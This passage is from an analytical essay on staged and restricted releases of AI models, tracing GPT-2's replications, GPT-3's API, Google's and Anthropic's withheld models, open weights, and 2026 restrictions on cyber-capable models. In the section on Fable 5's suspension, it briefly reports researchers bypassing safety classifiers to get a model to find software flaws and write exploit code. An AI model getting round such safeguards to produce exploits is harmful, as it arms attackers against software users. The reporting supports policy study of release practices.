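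His low figure is a little optimistic for the first group to attempt a replication. The students had to make nine more attempts to learn that their first was the best. Someone who could afford only one would have had to get it right the first time, without knowing that they had. Leahy made one serious attempt, training a model for about a week, and the result was poor. But once the students had published working code and settings, the next person could copy them, which made the low figure realistic.

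Each project cost the students far less than these amounts. Leahy spent €600 to €800 of his own money, mostly on preparing data and testing code, and Google gave him the rest.

### Why Google paid

Google's gifts made commercial sense, even though the company would soon withhold a chatbot of its own. Programmers have to write the code for a very large model to suit a particular kind of chip. Google rents out its own chips, called TPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's GPUs. If the first public copy of GPT-2 ran on TPUs, researchers who wanted to build on it would find it easiest to rent TPUs as well. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for Google's chips, and that for a while it took much less code to train such a model on them. This advantage lasted until NVIDIA published the Megatron code.

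Google was eager to supply Leahy with hardware. It first gave him access to some older chips, but they didn't have enough memory, and he had more or less given up when the staff of Google's free computing programme wrote to ask how he was finding the hardware. He mentioned that he had been trying to build GPT-2 and would have needed a whole cluster, and they offered him one.

The same programme supplied the Brown students. Grover also ran on Google's cloud, and the Salesforce researchers thanked the Google team for its help with CTRL. Google therefore helped with every large copy that threatened OpenAI's plan. It could have slowed this work considerably, for instance by asking applicants to talk to OpenAI first. Gokaslan thought he could have found computing power elsewhere, through a friend whose start-up had unused credits, but those credits also came from Google.

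The people running the programme asked the Brown students to publish quietly, so they knew about the controversy and evidently expected disapproval. Different parts of Google also acted differently, which makes it misleading to ask whether "Google" followed OpenAI. In 2019 its cloud business gave students the means to copy a withheld model, and in January 2020 its chatbot researchers withheld one of their own.

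### Salesforce's open release

Salesforce released CTRL in September 2019. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was the largest language model anyone had made public. Users could control it much better than they could control GPT-2, by starting with a code for the kind of text they wanted. The code could be a product rating, the name of a Reddit forum such as the one for conspiracy theories, or even an invented web address. Given a made-up CNN address with a date and a few words of a headline, CTRL wrote a matching news story. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to propagandists, but this argument did not apply to CTRL.

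The Salesforce team defended its decision at length in *CTRL* (2019), citing openness as a scientific principle and historical evidence that scientists' voluntary moratoriums have not worked well. Before the release, the team tried to foresee misuse of the model by writing out plausible futures instead of estimating probabilities. It also sought a review from experts at the Partnership on AI. With the model, it published some of the questions it had discussed beforehand, which came from early drafts of Partnership documents. It also included a code of conduct that it admitted had no legal force.

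The team also asked users to email it about how they were using CTRL so that it could monitor the effects. People planning a disinformation campaign presumably would not have written in, but the emails might have revealed accidental harm by well-meaning users, which also concerned the team.

Salesforce did not contact OpenAI's policy team before publishing CTRL, and Shevlane counts the release as a defection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), by OpenAI and its research partners, treats the decision to publish more favorably, listing it among the early trials of the Partnership on AI's work on responsible publication.

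Shevlane and OpenAI were judging Salesforce's release by different norms. Salesforce broke a norm of holding back large models, but it followed the norm Crootof wanted, considering possible harms before deciding, more visibly than some companies that withheld something. Microsoft withheld a piece of DialoGPT, which protected almost nobody, while Salesforce published everything but left a record of having thought about misuse. Counting restricted models would classify Microsoft as careful and Salesforce as careless, despite that record.

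### How long the delay lasted

Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 "a partial success". He estimates that a malicious person could first have downloaded a comparable model about four to seven months after OpenAI's announcement. Four months fits Grover, which an impostor might have obtained in early June. Zellers sent it to researchers after little more than a search for their names. Seven months fits CTRL, and the Brown copy appeared after just over six months.

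Perhaps half of this delay came from other groups following OpenAI's example. Grover appeared about three and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, and until then the main obstacle was probably the time it took to build a comparable model. If Zellers's team had published its largest generator immediately, the delay would have ended then. The next three months, until the Brown release, depended on several groups choosing to wait. The share due to restraint is larger if some of the groups that spoke to OpenAI privately had working copies before Grover.

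Any one of more than five groups could have ended the delay by publishing, so three months of restraint is respectable.

Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models released by others contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the full GPT-2 in November. OpenAI's public explanation put more weight on the lack of misuse and on what it had learned from its partners.

### Whether a norm had formed

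Much of this evidence can be traced to OpenAI, which wanted to show that its experiment had influenced people. Its August review and its November report both list followers. Crootof gives a similar list as evidence of OpenAI's influence, and thanks two OpenAI employees for conversations that informed her essay. She mentions neither the Brown copy nor CTRL, although both were public by the time she wrote. The three lists contain the same names, but they are not independent findings. The statements by Hugging Face and AI21 don't have this problem, because the companies published them themselves.

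Cameron had the same interest as his employer, but what he said about NVIDIA is fairly believable because it doesn't flatter OpenAI. He said that NVIDIA was afraid of the press, when he could have claimed that OpenAI's arguments had persuaded it.

From outside, fear of bad press and concern about misuse are hard to tell apart at first, because both lead a company to withhold its model's weights. A company that fears the press can publish them once journalists lose interest, whereas one that fears misuse would want some evidence that the danger had passed. Companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep a very large model to themselves. For Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and cost far more to replicate than GPT-2, the only evidence of the motive is Cameron's statement.

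A norm also needs people to disapprove when somebody breaks it, and there was little sign of such disapproval in 2019. OpenAI reported the Brown and Salesforce releases without criticism. Salesforce's long defence and Google's request for quiet suggest that researchers expected some objections. But when Leahy announced that he would publish his copy, he thought most people who responded were in favour. Zellers, who was holding back a large model himself, shared the announcement on Twitter as an argument against OpenAI's policy.

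## Whether the practice lasted from 2020 to 2025

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, private and sold access through an API. Over the next five years, most leading laboratories did much the same with their best models. Other developers published the weights of increasingly capable models, usually without stages. Restricted release therefore continued after GPT-2, but staged publication of weights became rare, and the restrictions that remained mostly served the commercial interests of the companies that imposed them.

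### Why OpenAI rented out GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. A user could get it to translate or correct grammar by typing a few examples of the task, without further training. OpenAI wanted it to attract less attention than GPT-2 had. Cameron told Shevlane that the company delayed the paper by some months because of worries about AGI, and that the wait was tense because another group might publish first. In May 2020 OpenAI released what he called "a really big, dull paper", with no blog post.

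The API began around January 2020 as an internal tool that let more of OpenAI's staff try the model. They soon noticed it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron said the company had "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Robin, from the policy team, saw the API as a way to follow up on "unfinished business from GPT-2".

When OpenAI (2020) announced the API that June, it gave both kinds of reason. Selling access would help pay for its research, and few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves. OpenAI could also narrow or widen access as it learned how people used the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) was more critical, noting that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

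OpenAI reviewed every GPT-3 application before it could go live. It asked who the end users were, how the customer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was. An app that wrote unlimited text from any prompt counted as riskier than one that kept to a topic or had a person check the output. OpenAI made these decisions for each customer and could reverse them, whereas its decision to release each of the four sizes of GPT-2 had been irreversible.

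This kind of control works only while nobody offers an equivalent model without it. For GPT-2, that depended partly on persuading students and rival companies to wait, and it lasted four to seven months. GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing to train, and the cost of the hardware delayed open equivalents for longer than coordination had. Shevlane found none in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3. Shevlane adds that rivals can sell similar models without undermining the arrangement, as long as they also police their users.

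The API did not stop GPT-3's abilities from becoming widely known. Searches for the model peaked in late July 2020, nearly two months after the paper, while early users were showing that it could write software. An API also could not address Connor Leahy's complaint. Most researchers had thought that simply making models bigger was silly, which he believed had usefully slowed progress, and GPT-3 proved them wrong. He called this "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever".

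Hosting also gave laboratories a commercial reason to keep weights private. OpenAI was mocked for withholding GPT-2's weights and earned nothing from it, but keeping GPT-3's weights private let it sell access to the model. After 2020, a laboratory that withheld its weights might have been copying OpenAI's caution or its business model. Cases where a laboratory held back a model it could have sold are more informative about whether the practice lasted.

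### Google's chatbot and image generator

Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while larger ones tended to be closed, especially those from big companies. Google and DeepMind closed their systems most often, while OpenAI usually restricted access without cutting it off entirely. The timing fits a norm that started with GPT-2, but it also fits the simpler explanation that more large companies became able to build such models and large companies are secretive.

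According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the team behind Google's chatbot Meena wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Such a staged release would have been a step towards openness for Google, but its leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said they refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

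The team developed Meena into LaMDA, which Google demonstrated in May 2021 with two prerecorded conversations. Google said at the time that its "highest priority" with such technology was to minimise the risks. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) described the work on measuring safety as "very early".

Google eventually staged LaMDA's release by feature. In 2022 it opened AI Test Kitchen, an app where people could try a few narrow demonstrations (Google, 2022). One let the user explore an imagined place, another broke a goal into smaller tasks, and a third talked only about dogs. Google could learn from the dog demonstration whether LaMDA stayed on topic, but little about how people would use a chatbot that discussed anything.

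Safety was only one of Google's reasons for waiting. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that soon after ChatGPT came out, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and its head of AI Jeff Dean told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". A chatbot that gives a single answer also leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer did harm. Timnit Gebru, who had left Google in the dispute over her paper, thought the company lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

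One episode supports her. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but dropped the idea when its engineer Blake Lemoine caused an internal controversy by concluding that the chatbot was sentient. Google said his concerns had no merit. If Google was right, the controversy made LaMDA more embarrassing to release but no more dangerous. However, this account comes from Lemoine himself.

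Google gave more specific reasons for withholding Imagen, an image generator it announced in May 2022 (9to5Google, 2022). The team had trained it partly on a collection of web images known to contain pornography and racist slurs. In small internal tests, it tended to generate people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google Research's *Imagen* cites these problems and the risk of misuse as reasons not to release the code or a public demonstration.

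Google published a paper on how Imagen worked, along with the prompts it used to compare Imagen with competitors. A rival laboratory could learn a lot from these, but they would be of little use to someone who wanted to make abusive pictures. Keeping rivals away was therefore probably not Google's main reason for withholding the model.

### DALL·E 2's waiting list

OpenAI released its image generator, DALL·E 2, to the public in stages over about six months. A limited number of trusted users got it in April 2022. On 18 May, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it would add up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. On 20 July, it began inviting a million people and selling extra credits at $15 for 115, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). It removed the waiting list on 28 September, when SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E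 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported more than 1.5 million active users.

These steps varied greatly in size. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have admitted about 9,000 between May and July, and it then invited over 100 times as many. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* attributes the expansion to what the company had learned and to growing confidence in its safety systems. But OpenAI took the largest step when it started charging, and it ended the waitlist the month after Stable Diffusion's weights became public. The dates don't show which reason mattered most, since a company that wants to sell a product also has reason to make it safe enough to sell.

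The DALL·E 2 release does offer some evidence that OpenAI had changed its approach because of an earlier release. OpenAI had let companies use GPT-3 commercially while academics were still testing it for bias. When a journalist asked whether that made sense, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team replied that "maybe that should change for future models". The article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes the preview of DALL·E 2 as a positive step for that reason. It also notes that OpenAI, in its own account of the risks, conceded that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest more in the technology.

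### The first Claude

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, held back a whole model because of that last danger. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company chose to use Claude for safety research instead of deploying it, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller.

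Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is the strongest case of restraint in the period, because the company gave up the chance to launch a popular chatbot before ChatGPT. Its reasoning is also close to the argument for withholding GPT-2. Anthropic says it generally avoids publishing work that would speed up progress in AI, and a striking public model could have done that. It doesn't say that the first Claude would have hurt its users.

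However, the account comes only from Anthropic, which published it when it was starting to offer Claude and had reason to present its late release as a virtue. As a new company, Anthropic may also have lacked the servers and staff for a public launch. A policy of not releasing first stops restraining a company once another company releases a model.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays a claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. According to the claim, Anthropic later released models it described as advancing the frontier, without acknowledging a change of policy. If that is right, the practice did not last at the laboratory that had given up the most for it. But an impression given in conversation is hard to check, and in *Core Views on AI Safety*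 Anthropic promises only to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities.

### Leaked weights and open weights

Other developers tried to control who received a model's weights, but found that a leak could end the first stage before they chose to. The leak of Stable Diffusion's weights only shortened Stability AI's waiting period, because the company already planned to publish them.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download.

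OpenAI gave the full GPT-2 to four partner institutions in 2019 without any known leak. The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each has a 1% chance of passing on the file, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four recipients and over 99% with 500. A developer that shares a model as a download therefore can't both screen recipients properly and serve a whole research community. It can come closer with an API, because a careless researcher can pass on only a password. In 2020, OpenAI was still admitting very few academics to GPT-3, although tens of thousands had applied.

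The leak did not make Meta more cautious. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company in June 2023 to question how it had assessed the risks. In July it published the weights of Llama 2 for most commercial uses, with no research-only stage, and it continued to publish larger models. If the AI field had had a norm of staged release, its own members would have questioned Meta as the senators did, but many AI researchers welcomed Meta's decision.

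Earlier, open release was mainly the policy of groups founded on openness, such as EleutherAI. Large companies have more practical motives. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI listed brand, recruitment and getting outside developers to improve a company's technology. Meta also loses little by giving away a model that its rivals sell, because it earns its money from advertising.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology. OpenAI then prepared its own open-weight language model, which it delayed that summer for more safety tests. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs had followed OpenAI's example in 2019 by waiting, but by 2025 OpenAI was adjusting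 its own policy in response to developers who didn't wait.

OpenAI still had good reasons to host its strongest models. In the 2024 comment, it described how it and Microsoft had found and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published those weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI would never have seen what they were doing.

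### What ChatGPT did to the price of waiting

Three months before ChatGPT, Meta released a similar chatbot called BlenderBot. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people found it boring "because it was made safe". For instance, it would change the subject if a user asked about religion. ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days.

A panel of Google executives met within two weeks to review the company's AI projects, and Pichai declared a "code red". According to Deccan Herald, which carried a New York Times report, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. It prioritized accuracy and safety for a demonstration of search with a chatbot, but set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Bard, a chatbot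 based partly on LaMDA's technology.

Google probably did not solve in ten weeks the problems it had cited for three years. The main change was that it now had more to lose by waiting. Google itself said that it often reassesses the conditions for a release and that, with so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

In the earlier example of two laboratories, a laboratory that delayed while its rival rushed got 0. If losing the lead is worse than people had thought and the true value is −3, a laboratory should wait only if it is more than 83% confident that its rival will too, up from 67%, even if nobody ridicules delay. Google no longer had to guess what its rival would do, because OpenAI had already released its chatbot.

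Waiting had hurt Google all along. According to Business Insider (2023), Daniel De Freitas started Meena as a side project with little official staff. He left in late 2021 with his colleague Noam Shazeer because Google would not release their chatbot, and they founded Character.AI, which released a similar product in 2022. Google still had LaMDA's weights but had lost the people who knew how to build it. OpenAI had also spent two years collecting user ratings and training its models on them, which Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech considered a real advantage.

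Google still released Bard in stages, testing it internally and with outsiders before opening it more widely. Microsoft hurried to put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and had to limit the length of conversations after some turned disturbing. ChatGPT shortened the stages and gave companies a reason to start them sooner.

### Competing explanations for closed models

Most of these companies had several reasons to keep a model closed, and they tended to announce the one that reflected best on them. But each reason would lead a company to behave slightly differently.

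| Reason | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The laboratory holds back a model it could sell, even when rivals do not | Claude in 2022, Imagen | Bard |
| Profit | It sells access and keeps the weights, unless it earns its money elsewhere | GPT-3, DALL·E 2 from July 2022, Meta's Llama 2 | Claude in 2022 |
| Protection from competitors | It hides its methods as well as the model | GPT-4 | Imagen, GPT-3 |
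| Cost of serving | It limits the number of users but has no reason to hide the weights | DALL·E 2's waiting list | GPT-3's weights, Imagen's code |
| Reputation | It waits until a rival has taken the first criticism | LaMDA and Bard | GPT-2 |

Profit explains the most cases, including the contrast between OpenAI and Meta. But it can't explain why OpenAI made paying customers pass a review, since a company interested only in sales would have approved more of them. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic held Claude back, unless Anthropic wasn't ready to sell it.

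The cost of running a model could well explain DALL·E 2's waiting list, since every picture was generated on OpenAI's computers. It is a weaker explanation for withholding the weights, because a company worried only about that cost would have published them and left users to pay for running the model.

Protection from competitors became more important over time. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper, but when it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Concealing the size does little to stop spammers, although it may slow a laboratory that would otherwise build the same thing carelessly.

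Concern for reputation explains Google's handling of its chatbots better than concern for safety does. Either could explain why Google held LaMDA back, but ChatGPT's release reduced only the risk to Google's reputation, not the risk to users, because the public had shown that it would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes. One Google employee told The Washington Post, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies. Google's restraint is therefore poor evidence of a norm among laboratories, though press coverage like GPT-2's may have contributed to the company's fears.

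### Putting the custom in writing

Several organisations tried to set out what a responsible developer should do. In 2021 the Partnership on AI published six voluntary recommendations, urging researchers, research managers and conferences to consider the consequences of their work earlier and discuss them openly. This is closer to the norm Crootof wanted than to staged release. Researchers had not even agreed on the premise behind such guidance. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of language researchers thought that professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release.

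In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued joint practices for deploying language models. They advised developers to publish rules for users and enforce them, for example by monitoring activity and approving applications in advance. Only a company that hosts its model can enforce rules in these ways. All three companies sold hosted access, so they were mostly recommending what they already did. A group like EleutherAI could not have complied without giving up open weights.

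The first frontier safety frameworks required more of the companies that wrote them. Anthropic had said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It published its policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. According to its 2024 comment, it would not deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium.

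OpenAI had no such threshold for GPT-2. But the frameworks depart from the idea of practising on safe models. A developer that follows one has to test every model but can release a model rated Low at once, so it gets regular practice in checking for danger and hardly any in withholding models. For a dangerous model, OpenAI suggested limiting API access at first and warning the operators of vital infrastructure, so that they had time to prepare. A company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in 2026, so the framework binds it only as far as it chooses.

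Governments mostly gave advice too. The guidance on AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, while the European Union's AI Act is legally binding (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024, *Ethics Whitepaper*). In its draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, first published in 2024, NIST asks developers to manage that risk before they deploy a model, but it cannot require them to.

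The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't prescribe how they release them. The EU's July 2025 code of practice offers developers one way to show that they comply. Its examples of safeguards include staged access, such as starting with vetted API users or not offering the weights for download at first. Developers that sign the code can choose other safeguards, and those that don't must satisfy the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta, which had the most to lose from a rule about weights, refused to sign it.

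## Restricted releases in 2026

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each delayed or restricted at least one of their strongest models. Most of these models were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and their developers had tested for that ability beforehand. The restrictions can therefore show whether developers hold back a model they believe is dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the original argument for withholding GPT-2, which was that developers should practise on a model that is probably safe. Anthropic did not mention GPT-2 when it announced the first of these restrictions, and neither did OpenAI when it explained why GPT-6 Astra needed one.

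Four causes could explain so many restrictions in one year: imitation, dangers the companies had measured, pressure from the US government, and failures in the companies' own tests and training. More than one cause often applied, so the table gives only the main one for each case.

| Date in 2026 | Model | First outside users | How long the restriction lasted | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations | No general release, but a safeguarded successor opened to everyone after nine weeks | Measured danger |
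| 30 April | GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | Approved defenders | Access by approval | Expected danger, perhaps imitation |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Mythos Preview's users | Access by application from October | Measured danger |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Nobody, after three days on sale | 19 days for Fable 5, 14 for some users of Mythos 5 | Government order |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | About 20 customers | 13 days | Government request |
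| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Selected organisations | Days for most paying users, longer for the strongest cyber features | Measured danger |
| By 15 September | A Muse model (Meta) | Nobody | No date given | Safety and security concerns |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Nobody | OpenAI dropped the planned October release | Failed internal tests |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Vetted cyber defenders | Paying customers to follow | Measured danger |
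| 30 November | Anthropic's next models | Nobody | General release paused, next training run moved to January | Precaution |

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations and did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. The company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them all to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

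Anthropic had been using the model this way for weeks and had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Automated tests had run a faulty line in the video software FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement. For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the secret details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April.

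OpenAI had no comparable evidence for its warning about GPT-2. Anthropic's evidence partly rebuts the charge of advertising, though it doesn't show how much an ordinary criminal could have done with the model. Defenders also had more to gain from a head start this time, because software makers can fix the flaws.

Part of the plan resembles the old argument for practising on safer models. Anthropic said it would first launch its new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview, and refine them there. Because it planned to release the Opus model, this suggests that a developer can practise for a dangerous model without withholding a safe one.

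On 9 June Anthropic released a successor under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests, passed most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber safeguards, and only existing preview users had access to it. Anthropic was staging the release by feature, choosing separately who could use the model's full cyber capabilities.

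Anthropic said in April that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Outsiders therefore knew the condition for the next stage in advance, unlike with GPT-2. But Anthropic set no measurable standard for the safeguards and decided for itself when they were ready.

Some of its other limits had little to do with hackers. The classifiers also looked for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said distillation could spread dangerous abilities, but preventing it also protects the company's business. Anthropic also gave subscribers access to Fable 5 in stages because it wasn't sure it had enough computing power to serve them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Anthropic extended subscribers' access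 again once OpenAI was selling a model of the same class.

By October the preview had become a permanent system in which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's best models, including Mythos 5.1. The original partners moved to a level called Specialized Access. A staged release normally ends when everyone has the same model, but Anthropic seems to have settled on giving different users access to different capabilities indefinitely.

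### How much the other companies copied

OpenAI followed so quickly that its restrictions look like imitation. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users in mid-April, and at the end of the month Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was restricting the next version too. Dataconomy (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 50 or so organisations with OpenAI's plan to reach a wider range of government bodies and infrastructure operators.

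But OpenAI had started the programme behind these models before Anthropic announced Mythos. Claw Times, a minor outlet relaying other publications' reports, dates the pilot to February, after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. That fits with OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which says that in February the company first deployed a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own framework required safeguards for that rating, so it had a reason to screen users whatever Anthropic did. Claw Times also notes that Axios corrected an early headline suggesting that OpenAI was staggering the release of a new model. OpenAI was releasing a separate security product to selected partners.

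Google had seen Anthropic's approach first-hand as a Glasswing launch partner. In September it released Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders through its own programme, Fairwind. Google may well have borrowed the programme's design from Anthropic, but it had been restricting its own models since Meena.

In 2019, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs said openly that they were holding back because OpenAI had. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI cited its own test results to justify restricting Astra, and Google cited what Argon could do. Anthropic's example probably affected how OpenAI and Google restricted their models more than whether they did.

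### The executive order of June 2026

Meanwhile, the US government had become interested in who got powerful models first. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process. According to its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works like this:

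1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
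4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Nothing in that section of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. The 30 days was a compromise. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

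A developer that takes part therefore releases its model in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners, then to the public. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although some news reports described them as the period before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners' stage may last, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

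### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed this voluntary order, the government sent Anthropic a compulsory export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it turned both models off for everyone.

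The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

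Anthropic said it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Amazon's method had bypassed some of this extra blocking without reaching the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. Anthropic objected that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such methods, and that the government would essentially halt new releases across the industry if it recalled every model with a narrow weakness. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process with clear rules.

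The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend. But independent specialists were at least as critical. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models also pose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis. He also thought the action would help China, whose models stayed available.

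Politics may have played a part. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks conceded there was some truth in the warning.

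His complaint suggests that a developer that restricts a model with a prominent warning may lose some control over what happens to the next one. Neither side of the GPT-2 dispute had made much of this risk. Critics in 2019 worried that people would stop listening to AI developers, but officials in 2026 did listen, and then acted on their own view of the danger.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

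If Stamos is right, the suspension was an unusually expensive false alarm. It was possible only because Anthropic hosted its models, and it would not have worked on Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. On 26 June it gave about 20 customers a preview of the three models in the series, the strongest of which was Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for the limited preview and that OpenAI had shared the customers' names with the government. Techopedia relays reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had warned Altman by phone not to release the models publicly without approval, and that the government would approve customers one by one.

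OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. Altman objected more narrowly, writing in a post quoted by TechCentral that he had nothing against extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The distinction is a good one, because a government can test a model without deciding which companies get a commercial advantage from it, and officials have no obvious expertise in choosing between customers.

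OpenAI's own standard did not require a restricted release for Sol. The company tested the model on two widely used browsers, Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI also said that its tests could not capture every way of using the model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

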